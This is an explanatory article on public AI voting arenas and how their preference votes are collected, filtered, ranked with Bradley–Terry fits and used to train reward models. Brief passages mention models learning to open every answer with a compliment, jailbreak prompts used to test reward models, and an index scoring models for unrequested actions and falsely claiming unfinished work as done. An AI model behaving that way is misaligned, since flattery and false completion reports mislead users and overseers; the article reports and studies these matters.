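# Public voting contests and arenas as a source of preference data for generative models

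## What public voting on AI outputs is, and what the votes are used for

Public voting on AI outputs is a way to judge generative models, programs that make text, pictures, video or code on request. A website shows visitors two results for the same request and asks which is better. If the site hides the models' names until after the vote, it is called an arena. The operators turn the votes into a public ranking, and developers use records of the same kind of choice to train new models. An arena for chatbots has existed since the spring of 2023. The company behind it, now called Arena, was valued at $3.1 billion in October 2026.

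In 2023, a visitor to Chatbot Arena, as the site was then called, could type anything into a text box, such as a request for a cover letter or a question about a leaking tap. Two answers appeared side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor could continue the conversation if neither was clearly better, then pressed a button to choose one of the answers, declare a tie or vote "both are bad". The models' names appeared only after the vote. The platform chose which two models the visitor saw, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The site's builders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, counted an average of 1.3 turns per conversation in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), their paper on how the site works, so the typical vote followed a single question.

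Voting on pictures is quicker than voting on text because there is nothing to read. On *Pick-a-Pic*, a web app that researchers opened in 2023, visitors typed a description (such as a fox asleep in a library), looked at two images made from it and chose one. Arena's site has since moved well beyond chat. In November 2026, its front page had a free sign-up and listed a browser game, a dashboard and an online shop as things visitors could have a model build.

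### Two uses for one click

The visitor's text is the prompt, and each response to it is an output. The visitor's click records a pairwise comparison, a choice between two outputs for the same prompt. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons because they could not expect a crowd of strangers to share a grading scale. Two people might give the same answer seven and five out of ten, but both can say which of two answers they prefer. Saving the prompt, the two outputs and the choice many thousands of times produces preference data.

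Chatbot Arena collects votes to rank models. The usual tests at the time gave every model the same fixed list of questions with known answers. Chiang and colleagues objected that people ask chatbots open-ended questions that have no answer key, and that published test questions can leak into later models' training data. Votes on new prompts avoid both problems. The site estimates each model's strength from the wins and losses using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that predicts how often one competitor beats another from the difference between their strengths.

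Training starts from the same kind of record and does something else with it. In the usual recipe a developer first builds a reward model, a second program that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. For each pair in the data, the developer adjusts the reward model so that the output people chose gets a higher number than the one they passed over. After enough pairs it can score outputs that no person has looked at. The developer then lets the generative model produce outputs, scores them, and adjusts it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This last step is preference optimization. (Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the generative model on the pairs directly.)

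*Pick-a-Pic* used its visitors' choices to train PickScore, a reward model for images that predicted people's choices better than people did. The paper used PickScore to compare image generators, and to get better pictures from existing generators without further training by ranking the candidate images.

Ranking and training use different parts of the record. Ranking requires the name of the model that wrote each answer but not the text, while training a reward model of the usual kind requires the text but not the names. The log that Chatbot Arena's operators released in August 2024 covers 1,799,991 battles, as the site calls its comparisons. It includes the models' names, the votes, the times, and various tags and counts, but according to Chen and colleagues it has no text from any prompt or answer. Anyone can therefore use it to rebuild the leaderboard, but not to train such a reward model.

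A bias in the votes can be harmless when they are used to rank models but serious when they are used to train them. Suppose voters slightly prefer answers that open with a compliment, and every model opens with one about a third of the time. No model gains on the leaderboard, because a bias tends to cancel out of a ranking when it favors all models equally. But in many individual pairs only one answer opens with a compliment, and that answer wins a little more often than it should. A reward model trained on those pairs will score compliments highly, and a chatbot tuned against that reward model may end up opening every answer with one.

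Chen and colleagues documented a flaw of this sort when they examined whether users who complain that a chatbot has got worse have themselves changed. They analyzed 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% across the group. It also rose over time among votes from the same voter, as identified by network address. Meanwhile, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend in 2024, when most of the voting took place.

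A simple model of the voter can explain this. The voter judges the quality of each answer and has a threshold for what is acceptable. If even the better answer falls below it, the voter presses "both are bad"; otherwise the better answer wins. As people get used to stronger models, the threshold rises (or they look harder and notice more faults, which has the same effect here), so more pairs are voted "both are bad". The better answer in each pair stays the same. The winner's share could still have changed if the pairs that dropped out had differed from those that remained, but in the 2024 data it did not.

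This drift does not affect a leaderboard that depends on which answer won. It is a problem for developers who use the verdicts to teach a model what counts as an acceptable answer, because an answer that passed in 2023 might have failed in 2024. Developers who train only on which answer won would mostly avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in circulation and measuring the drift on them. When they corrected each model's record using the drift seen in other models' pairs, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

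Some flaws in voting data do more damage to a ranking than to a training set. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes in total, and the average model had about 8,000. Four hundred dishonest votes for an average model would have made up 5% of its votes, which could be enough to change its rank if its neighbors on the leaderboard had close scores. The same 400 votes would have made up less than 0.2% of a training set pooled from the whole site.

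### From photo contests to Arena

People rated pictures online long before models could generate them from prompts. Members of DPChallenge, an amateur photo contest website, have scored one another's entries from 1 to 10 since 2002. In 2012 researchers compiled about 250,000 of these photographs and their scores into a dataset called AVA, and by 2022 developers were using such ratings to help choose training images for image generators. That year, many people used image generators in Discord chat rooms, where a user typed a prompt, a bot posted several images, and the user picked one to enlarge or keep. Each pick was effectively a vote, although nobody had asked users to vote. In early 2023 researchers turned picks from the Discord server of Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator, into training data.

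Companies kept most records of this kind private, which was the stated reason for building Pick-a-Pic and releasing its data. For text, contributors were as scarce as data. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, had released preference data from 338,704 conversations, but only 143 people had produced them, according to a comparison by Chiang and colleagues. Chatbot Arena had reached 90,051 users by January 2024, writing in well over a hundred languages, although 77% of the conversations were in English.

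Chatbot Arena began as a project of LMSYS, a group of researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site, dates the launch to May 2023, but the public log starts on 24 April. The site later became a separate project called LMArena, then a company in 2025. It took the name Arena in 2026 as it expanded beyond language models, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*.

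Arenas for images and video opened outside LMArena in 2024, including those run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By January 2026, LMArena was collecting votes on text, images, video, web search and web development. Its Code Arena came to cover whole applications, including their databases and logins. Agent Mode, which started around May 2026, tests agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. With this mode, the site has partly moved away from voting. AI Engineer describes it as measuring how often models complete the task and how often they make things up.

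The number of votes grew slowly at first and then very fast. The total rose from 240,000 in January 2024 to about 1.8 million that August and more than 3 million by April 2025. In January 2026 LMArena announced that its visitors had cast 50 million votes since the previous May. Sacra, an investment research firm, put the total for June 2026 at 82 million, with 10 million visitors a month. News coverage from the same month gives a total of just over 10 million, which is hard to reconcile with LMArena's January figure and may confuse votes with visitors.

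Sacra's figures also include 700 million conversations, or roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of these conversations gave people nothing to vote on, because the site has long let them chat with a single model. But many people evidently come to use the free models and leave without voting.

### Who pays for the votes

Voters pay nothing, and for two years the site had no product to sell. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI labs and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models do with its visitors. Annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $30 million when the company raised money in January 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that it had reached $100 million by June. Constantin also cites the chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, as saying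 that customers pay for what they use, so the income does not recur as a subscription would. Revenue rises when labs are testing many models and could drop quickly if they stopped.

Endeavor, a network that supports entrepreneurs and whose investment fund has put money into Arena, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek among the developers that submit models, both before and after release. A lab that submits a model before release can find out how the public likes it while there is still time to change it, and Arena presents this as part of the appeal. In its January announcement, LMArena wrote that labs need feedback they can act on to improve their models, and it named fresh, expert-level data among the things its customers wanted. LMArena did not say that any particular lab trains on the votes, but its statements do mean that it sells its measurements partly as a way to change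 the models it measures, and that it sells them to the kind of firm its leaderboard ranks.

Arena's valuation has risen quickly. The company raised $100 million in a first round in May 2025 and $150 million in a second in January 2026. The second round valued it at $1.7 billion, nearly three times its valuation in the first, according to Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. The venture capital firms Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led that round, according to *Arena, 3,1 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 200 milyon dolar yatırım aldı* (2026), from the Turkish technology news site Webrazzi. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), from the fund-industry site HedgeCo.Net, gives the same terms and puts annualized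 revenue at over $100 million, which makes the valuation about thirty times revenue. The revenue figure reported in June was also $100 million, so the newer one gives little indication of growth since the summer.

Arena started by asking people which of two answers they liked better, and it now also grades how models behave. Along with its October funding round, it released what it calls an Alignment Index, meant to measure how far models stray from human values in real use. According to *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese news site DoNews, the index ranks models on three kinds of misconduct: taking actions nobody requested, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished work that is not finished.

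Labs and investors are betting that a vote for the better of two outputs carries information about what people want from a model. How much it carries depends on who votes, since nobody selects the voters, and on what people reward after a quick look. Some voters and developers also have reasons to sway the results in their favor. Training a model to win these votes may change the model in other ways.

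## How voting sites attract and reward their voters

A voting site has to attract voters and get them to vote for what they prefer. Rewarding people for voting can make the second task harder, because it brings in people who want the reward and may not care much which picture is better. Sites differ a good deal in what they offer, and one way to compare them is by whether a voter who clicked at random would lose anything.

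### Voting to get a better picture

Pick-a-Pic shows visitors two images made from their prompt and lets them pick one or declare a tie. When they pick one, it stays on screen and the app replaces the other with a new image. This repeats until the visitor changes the prompt. Someone who wants a good picture of a sleeping fox therefore has a selfish reason to vote honestly, since picking the worse image discards the better one.

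By the time of its paper, *Pick-a-Pic* had gathered 968,965 comparisons from 66,798 prompts and 6,394 users, or about 150 per user and 14 or 15 per prompt. In runs this long, an image that has survived several rounds is probably good, while each challenger is newly generated. If images differed only in quality and arrived in random order, the tenth would have a one-in-ten chance of beating the best of the previous nine. Many pairs therefore probably match a strong image against a challenger that loses, and the same image appears repeatedly. When the builders trained PickScore, they gave less weight to comparisons from prompts that had produced many.

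The builders found their users on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. They wanted people who were making images for their own purposes, on the theory that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what it was supposed to produce, while a hired rater has to guess. To see how well outsiders do, they asked friends and colleagues to predict which image the user had picked. The outsiders scored only 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. Missing context probably explains some of their errors, but it cannot explain all of them, because PickScore had no access to the user's intentions either and scored 70.5%. Some of the users' choices may have been close to arbitrary.

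The builders added the tie button after a pilot in which they tried four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The last version did best both at keeping people voting and at getting different people to agree. Without a tie option, people have to choose at random between equally good images, and the dataset records those choices as preferences.

For each comparison, the app logged the prompt, both images, the choice and an anonymized user ID, and users agreed to have this data published. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. The builders banned people who ran several copies of the app at once, voted unreasonably fast, or generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. They also capped each user at 1,000 interactions, a limit they raised from time to time. At the original cap, one user could have supplied at most about 0.1% of the total.

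### Free answers, then the names

Visitors to a chat arena get their main reward, two free answers, before they vote. Someone who asks about a leaking tap can read both answers and close the page. Chiang and colleagues expected that a free service with no restrictions on what people could type would attract users and produce a varied set of real requests. The service seems to have attracted users, though most conversations end without a vote.

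People who come for the output bring prompts that matter to them, which is what a developer would want to test. But only some of them vote, and the site can offer them little for the extra click except the models' names. Any of the buttons will reveal the names, so curious visitors have a reason to vote but no reason to vote carefully. Curiosity probably also affects who votes, because visitors who want to know which model was which are likely to follow the models already, and a public leaderboard appeals to the same sort of person.

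*compar:IA* (2026) describes an arena run by the French government that reveals to voters the two models' names and descriptions, along with an estimate of the environmental impact of producing the answers. The site bases the estimate on the length of the output and on each model's size and architecture. This gives people with no interest in the competition between AI labs a reason to vote, and it may attract different voters, such as those who care about energy use. Users can react to individual messages as well as choose the better conversation, so the site can record that a conversation was good until the third reply.

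compar:IA leaves the prompt to the user too, but its French version suggests some for people who face the empty box without an idea. As of February 2026, users took up these suggestions in fewer than 6% of queries. In both arenas the log holds real requests, some of them presumably personal, and Chatbot Arena made users accept terms that let the operators publish the data before they could type anything.

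### Midjourney's free hours

Subscriptions to Midjourney's image generator include "Fast" hours, which give priority time on the company's graphics processors, and subscribers have been able to earn more by rating images. According to Midjourney's help page *Earn Free Hours*, each of the day's top 2,000 raters gets one hour. Midjourney supplies the image pairs, so raters write no prompts, and asks them to choose based on personal taste.

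Here voters lose nothing by clicking at random, and it is faster. In *Halting free-gpu rewards*, Midjourney told its users that it was suspending the scheme because of "extensive automation / abuse". It estimated the abuse at perhaps as much as 50%, without specifying whether it meant half the raters or half the ratings. Midjourney used the ratings to fill the site's front page and to help improve its algorithms, so bad votes could harm both. The company said it would rely on altruism and fun instead of rewards.

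Midjourney later brought the reward back in *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours*, again offering the top 2,000 raters a free GPU hour each day. It added new bot detection and warned that people who pressed buttons at random might lose their accounts. The same instructions included a tip on which keys to use to rate fastest.

The reward gives voters an incentive to hurry. Why Try AI's *Midjourney Pricing*, a guide by a user of the service, puts the cost of an extra Fast hour at $4 and estimates that around 100 ratings were enough to reach the top 2,000. A voter could earn that $4 hour in about 17 minutes at ten seconds a pair, or in under three and a half minutes at two seconds a pair. The hours expire after 30 days and only subscribers can use them, which must keep out most passers-by and makes the reward worth most to people who generate so many images that they run out of Fast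 time.

Midjourney has since added personalized images as another kind of reward. Its *Complete Tasks* lists several rating jobs. In one, subscribers pick favorites from a grid, and the site uses their choices to personalize the images it makes for them. In another, they compare pairs of images to help calibrate a new version of the generator before release, and can press Skip if they like neither. Personalization gives subscribers a reason to choose honestly, much as Pick-a-Pic did, because if they click at random, the images they get won't reflect their tastes.

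Personalization may give voters a reason to keep rating only up to a point. The pseudonymous AI writer gwern rated 5,445 images in about a week to try it out and found that it worked, but that ratings beyond the first 400 or so added very little. The only incentives left for the other five thousand were the free hour, which gwern found easy to win, and goodwill. The goodwill faded after dozens of attention checks, the test items that a site inserts to catch people who are not looking. After so many ratings, gwern also had to make an effort not to keep approving the same glossy, unimaginative pictures. This is one person's account, and gwern is an unusually critical rater, but a daily contest for the most ratings encourages the long sessions in which that kind of tiredness sets in.

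gwern's other complaint was about the pairs themselves. Many put together images with nothing in common, such as a photograph of a swimsuit model and an abstract painting. Such a vote is not a pairwise comparison in the usual sense, because the two images answer different prompts, and nobody can tell whether the voter disliked the photo, the swimsuit or the style. Many of these choices were also predictable. In information theory, a choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, while a choice that an observer could predict 95% of the time carries less than 0.3 bits. A thousand votes of the predictable kind are worth fewer than 300 on evenly matched pairs, however carefully the voter makes them.

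### Cash for opinions at Yupp

Yupp paid users for their feedback. It launched in June 2025 with $33 million from investors and access to more than 500 models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). Users typed a prompt, received two or more answers, chose the best and gave reasons. They earned credits, which they could use for more prompts or put toward a payout in cash or cryptocurrency. Yupp intended the combined feedback to help AI developers improve their models.

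A reporter's test in Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* describes the experience. Each round of feedback earned a digital scratch card, usually worth between 0 and 250 credits, with 1,000 credits to the dollar. Payouts stopped at $10 a day and $50 a month. The reporter made $6 in about half an hour. If all of that came from scratch cards at the usual maximum, it took 24 of them, or one every 75 seconds, and in each of those intervals the user had to write a prompt, read at least two answers and explain a preference. (Credits that Yupp gave new users may have made up part of the sum.)

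Yupp tried to avoid paying for volume alone. It charged for prompts, 50 credits by default according to the cryptocurrency newsletter Bankless, so that even people who clicked at random had to spend credits. But a tester at the technology site Make Tech Easier usually earned back more than each prompt cost, so if that tester was typical, the charge was a weak deterrent. Yupp also promised more credits for better feedback, but opinions have no correct answers, and it is hard to see how the company could have known which feedback was better. The Tom's Guide reporter noticed that choosing more of the feedback options seemed to earn more credits, though that impression comes from about an hour of semi-random payouts and may be wrong. If it was right, Yupp was paying for the amount of feedback, and its users had a reason to select every option that was not plainly false.

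Payment can change the prompts as well as the votes. Tom's Guide advised readers who wanted to earn more to ask about coding, image generation or logic puzzles, because prompts that challenge the models tended to yield higher-value feedback. People who follow that advice may write good test questions, but they have no use for the answers, which removes the main advantage that Pick-a-Pic's builders saw in letting users write their own prompts. Make Tech Easier found that chats were private by default and that users paid half as much if they made them visible to others.

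Yupp recorded each choice, along with the reasons for it, as a digitally signed entry on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. This protects votes against later tampering but doesn't filter out careless ones.

On 31 March 2026 the company announced that it was shutting down. It had attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying AI labs, but not enough demand to sustain the business, according to ifeng's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). The company attributed its failure to the market, so the failure is not evidence that paid votes are bad data, though it does show that paying voters does not guarantee a product that labs will buy. Arena sells to the same kind of customer and does not pay its voters.

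### What games and payment do to quality

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published experiments in which they varied how much they paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers did more when they were paid more, but their work was no more accurate. In a word-puzzle task, paying for each finished puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found. By that standard, Midjourney's contest is awkwardly designed, because it counts individual ratings, the smallest unit of work in the task.

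Games can work better than payment. The best-known example is the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish put online in 2003 to get people to label pictures. It showed the same picture to two strangers who could not communicate, and they scored when both typed the same word. The easiest way to agree was to describe the picture, so players who were trying to win also labelled honestly. In four months, 13,630 unpaid players produced nearly 1.3 million labels. Designs like this are called games with a purpose. In 2012, Carsten Eickhoff and colleagues turned a paid job, judging whether material was relevant to a search topic, into a game and compared it with the ordinary version. The game produced high-quality judgments at much lower pay and attracted fewer cheats, perhaps because people who only want money find a game a slow way to earn it.

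These results count against the idea that play makes people careless, but it is less clear that they apply to preference data. Whether a picture contains a dog or a document is relevant to a topic depends little on who is judging, so a designer can reward players for agreeing with each other. If an arena gave points for agreement, voters would start guessing what most people like, and anyone with unusual taste would learn to hide it. Voting sites can borrow other features of games, such as Yupp's scratch cards and its bonuses for returning day after day, but those reward people for showing up. The ESP Game's scoring rule kept its players honest, and there is no obvious equivalent for matters of taste. Pick-a-Pic came closest by making the preferred image the prize.

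### Two weeks in Basque

Some projects need particular people more than they need many votes. Fewer than a million people speak Basque well, and a company that supplies paid raters would probably struggle to find hundreds of them. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) wanted native speakers to judge a family of Basque chatbots they had trained, so they appealed directly to the language community and ran a 14-day arena open to any Basque speaker. About 1,680 people took part and made 12,890 judgments, an average of fewer than eight each, compared with about 150 on Pick-a-Pic.

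Participants registered their education and their command of Basque, then wrote their own prompts. They judged each pair of answers twice, once for content and once for language quality, choosing A, B or a tie each time. If the two verdicts conflicted, they also judged overall quality. Splitting the vote was useful because many models write poor Basque even when they get the facts right. The separate votes showed that the largest of the new models matched the commercial chatbots GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on language but fell behind GPT-4o on content.

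Sainz and colleagues offered prizes for activity. As usual, this raised participation but also the number of people who voted as often as possible without caring how. The team banned these voters using automatic rules and manual review. The remaining votes look usable, since the ranking they produced agreed closely with the models' average results on standard Basque-language tests (a rank correlation above 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order). That is reassuring but not a very demanding check, because only some of the models had trained on a body of Basque text, and differences that large can show up in a ranking despite a lot of careless voting. Most participants also had a university degree and spoke Basque natively or nearly so, which makes them better suited to judging grammar than to showing what the public wants.

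### Catching careless votes

No site can check whether a stated preference is true, so sites check how voters behave. SlopBench, a small arena for AI prose, uses most of the common safeguards (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026). It shows visitors two texts written for the same task and asks which is sloppier, meaning more stiff and repetitive in the way readers associate with AI. Visitors can also mark both. The site makes them prove they are human, rejects votes cast faster than a person could read, limits how quickly one visitor can vote, and caps how many of each visitor's votes count toward the results.

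The test for humans stops simple bots but not a bored person. A minimum reading time stops people from clicking straight through, but they can look at something else until the time is up. The minimum also has to suit the material. Two seconds may be enough for a pair of pictures, but most readers need a couple of minutes for two 300-word answers. A cap limits the harm that one careless or obsessive person can do, but it discards some honest work by the most devoted voters and doesn't improve any single vote. Attention checks try the patience of the voters most worth keeping, as gwern's experience suggests. None of these measures does much to stop a voter who is deliberately trying to move a ranking and is willing to spend time on it.

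These rules all depend on what the site logs. For each vote, SlopBench stores the two models, the task, the visitor's country, the time spent on the page, and a scrambled form of the visitor's network address, which lets it recognize repeat voters without keeping the address itself. This is enough to enforce the rules, but for older votes the site did not record which exact texts the visitor saw, so Roongta and colleagues can compare models but cannot work out what in the writing put people off.

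Filtering can also make the results hard to audit. The site's counter showed 1,587 accepted votes. Each vote should have added two entries to the models' records, for a total of 3,174, but the 18 models in the paper had only 2,914. The missing entries may belong to other models on the site, or the cap on votes per visitor may have removed them. Roongta and colleagues could not check by rebuilding the ratings because the raw vote log was unpublished.

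## How votes become scores and training signals

After discarding the votes they distrust, arenas fit the Bradley–Terry model to the remaining results between pairs of models. This method accounts for the strength of each opponent, whereas ranking by share of votes won would place a model too high if it had mostly met weak rivals. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the method in 1952, and people also use it to rank tennis players and basketball teams.

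### Fitting the strengths

The model gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give A a 50% chance, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every strength would change no prediction.

The strengths can't be observed directly, so the site's software uses maximum likelihood to find the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. This is easy with two models. If A won 60 votes out of 100, the best gap in strength is the one that predicts 60%. With three models, usually no set of strengths fits every result exactly. Suppose A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C, each in 60 votes out of 100. The first two results imply that A should have beaten C about 69 times. The best fit predicts 57,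 57 and 63 wins. Each prediction is slightly off, but each model's predicted total exactly matches its real total, which for A is 120 wins. Every fit of this kind reproduces the totals, which matters when voters disagree.

Strengths such as 0.4 or −1.2 mean little to most readers, so arenas convert them to the scale of Elo ratings from chess, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one. The conversion multiplies each strength by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adds a constant. Chatbot Arena chose the constant so that an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, scored exactly 1,114, as Huang, Shen and colleagues explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025). The height of an arena score is therefore arbitrary, and only the gaps carry information. In these units the formula becomes

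P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Chatbot Arena's early leaderboards used real Elo ratings, which change after every game according to how surprising the result was. These scores never settle, as Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024). They keep following the latest results, which is useful for chess players, whose skill changes. A fixed version of a chatbot is supposed to stay the same, so the site switched to fitting all the votes at once, weighting old and new votes equally. This also assumes that voters don't change, which seems tolerable for rankings because the stronger model's share of decided votes showed no trend in 2024, even as people grew harder to please.

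The formula can't represent ties, so Chatbot Arena counted each tie as one win for each model and each decided vote as two wins for the winner. A tie is therefore worth half a win to each side.

The site also has to correct for how it chooses pairs. Chiang and colleagues designed it to favor pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. The fit therefore gives less weight to votes on pairs that the site was likely to show, so that the scores approximate what they would have been if all pairs had appeared equally often. LMArena has published the software behind its leaderboards, a package called Arena-Rank, so anyone can check the calculations on released data.

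### The ranking of 23 November 2026

According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall text ranking on 23 November with 1527 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503. A gap of 24 points means odds of 1.15 to 1, so the formula predicts that the leader wins about 53% of decided votes between the two. (If Arena still counts ties as half-wins, the 53% includes them. With one vote in three a tie, the leader's share of the decided votes would be nearer 55%.)

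Few people would notice a lead like that, because someone who compared the two models once a day for a month could expect the leader to win 16 times and lose 14. By the same formula, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, which was in 30th place with 1482 points, would still win about 44% of its votes against the leader.

Both scores also have a margin of error, ±10 for Gemini 4 Carbon and ±9 for Claude Fable 5.2, since each had only about 4,000 to 5,000 votes. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model with 84,188 votes, had a margin of ±3. If the errors for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are independent, the 24-point gap between them could plausibly be anything from 11 to 37 points. The lead is therefore probably real but small, with a predicted share of about 52% to 55% for the leader.

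Arena also reports a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could hold given every model's margin of error. Applied to the published scores, its rule gives Gemini 4 Carbon a spread of first to third, and Claude Fable 5.2 a spread from third to below tenth. Arena treats models with overlapping spreads as tied, so these two were tied despite ranking first and seventh, even though their score intervals (1517 to 1537 and 1494 to 1512) do not overlap. The rule is cautious because it allows for the worst case for every model at once.

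A capability index from the same weeks ranks the models differently. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models tests that include fixing real software, doing scientific research tasks on a computer and answering hard factual questions. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for a quarter of the total score (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Gemini 4 Neon took third place a day later (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

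| Model | Arena, text | Arena, web development | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 (1st) | 1769 (4th) | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 (3rd) | 1765 (6th) | 61 (3rd) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 (5th) | 1819 (2nd) | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 (7th) | 1824 (1st) | 1st |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not in top ten | 1766 (5th) | 2nd |

GPT-6.2 Astra was new and may not have had enough votes to enter the text ranking, but that does not explain the result for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In late October, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the index and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50. A month later, Argon was second in Arena's text ranking and GPT-6 Astra was not in the top ten.

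Public votes do not always disagree with tests. The web development scores also come from public votes, and there Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 55 points, which means it should win about 58% of votes between the two. Much of the difference between the text and web development results may come from what people ask for. Every leading model can draft a cover letter, so a vote between two cover letters has little to do with capability, while a visitor who asks for an online shop can check whether it works. Text voters may also be rewarding something other than capability, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

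### One score for people who disagree

A fit with one strength per model can only treat disagreement between voters as chance. But voters also disagree systematically, for instance because some want a short answer and others want detail. The fit can't record who wanted what, so it blends their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the resulting order is the same as in a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals each voter ranks below it.

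When voters rank three models, a Borda count gives a model two points for each first place and one for each second. Suppose 60 voters rank A over B over C, and another 40 rank B over C over A. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 (60 from the first group and 80 from the second), and C gets 40. B wins, although 60 of the 100 voters prefer A to B. Without C in the contest, A would have won by 60 to 40.

The Bradley–Terry model also ranks B first. If each of the 100 people votes on every pair, the best fit puts B 53 points above A, which predicts that B wins 58% of the votes between them. B actually wins 40%. This happens because, as noted earlier, the fit always reproduces each model's total wins. When all pairs appear equally often, the model with the higher fitted strength must also have more total wins, because the fit predicts that it does better against every common opponent. B has 140 wins,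 40 against A and 100 against C, while A has 120. These totals are also their Borda scores. Refitting without C puts A ahead by 70 points.

B is a defensible winner. Nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last, and many voting theorists would accept a compromise candidate. It is harder to defend a method in which the order of A and B depends on whether C is on the site. Developers could exploit this dependence by entering extra models, as *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows.

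The groups of 60 and 40 could also be kinds of request rather than people. If A writes better code and B is a decent all-rounder, the same votes can come from a single person who asks about code 60% of the time. The leaderboard then reflects visitors' mix of requests, and someone with a different mix might be better off with the second-place model.

A vote also doesn't record how much the voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' choices. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for students from low-income families. If 80 of every 100 customers each lose one unit of usefulness from a mention of the grant, and the other 20 each gain 50, mentioning it does far more good than harm. But it loses the vote by 80 to 20,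 and a chatbot trained on those votes stops mentioning it.

More votes would not fix this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even with unlimited data, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the option with the highest average benefit. They also found that the fitted order does match the order of average benefit if the hidden differences between voters act like the same random noise on every option. The problem therefore comes from disagreement specific to particular options, such as the grant. Ignoring intensity does prevent a small group with extreme preferences from dominating the result.

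The proof assumes that all pairs are equally common and that each option's score can be set independently. Leaderboards come fairly close to meeting these assumptions after the reweighting. A reward model meets them less well because it computes each score from the content of the output, so the scores cannot be set one by one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the blending in a real training set from Anthropic, in which hired raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half of the data and on both together, then tested them on pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained only on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful reply in 52.4% of pairs. The one trained only on the harmlessness half did so in 3.7%, but was no better than chance at telling which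 ordinary answers were helpful. The model trained on both preferred the harmful reply in 25.1%. This is evidence that the two standards were blended, but not that the Borda count in particular was responsible, since any method of averaging might have given a result in between. When the team trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each output, and judged outputs by the low end of the range, the figure fell to 13.4%, but accuracy in judging helpfulness also fell by two percentage points.

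### Two votes at the top

A ranking can also depend on surprisingly few votes. Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to delete from an arena's record to change which model came first. Testing every combination would take too long, so they approximated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the votes that contributed most, and refitted the ranking on the remaining votes to check whether the order had changed. The method can miss a fragile ranking, but the refit confirms any change it reports.

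| Dataset | Judges | Deletions that changed first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

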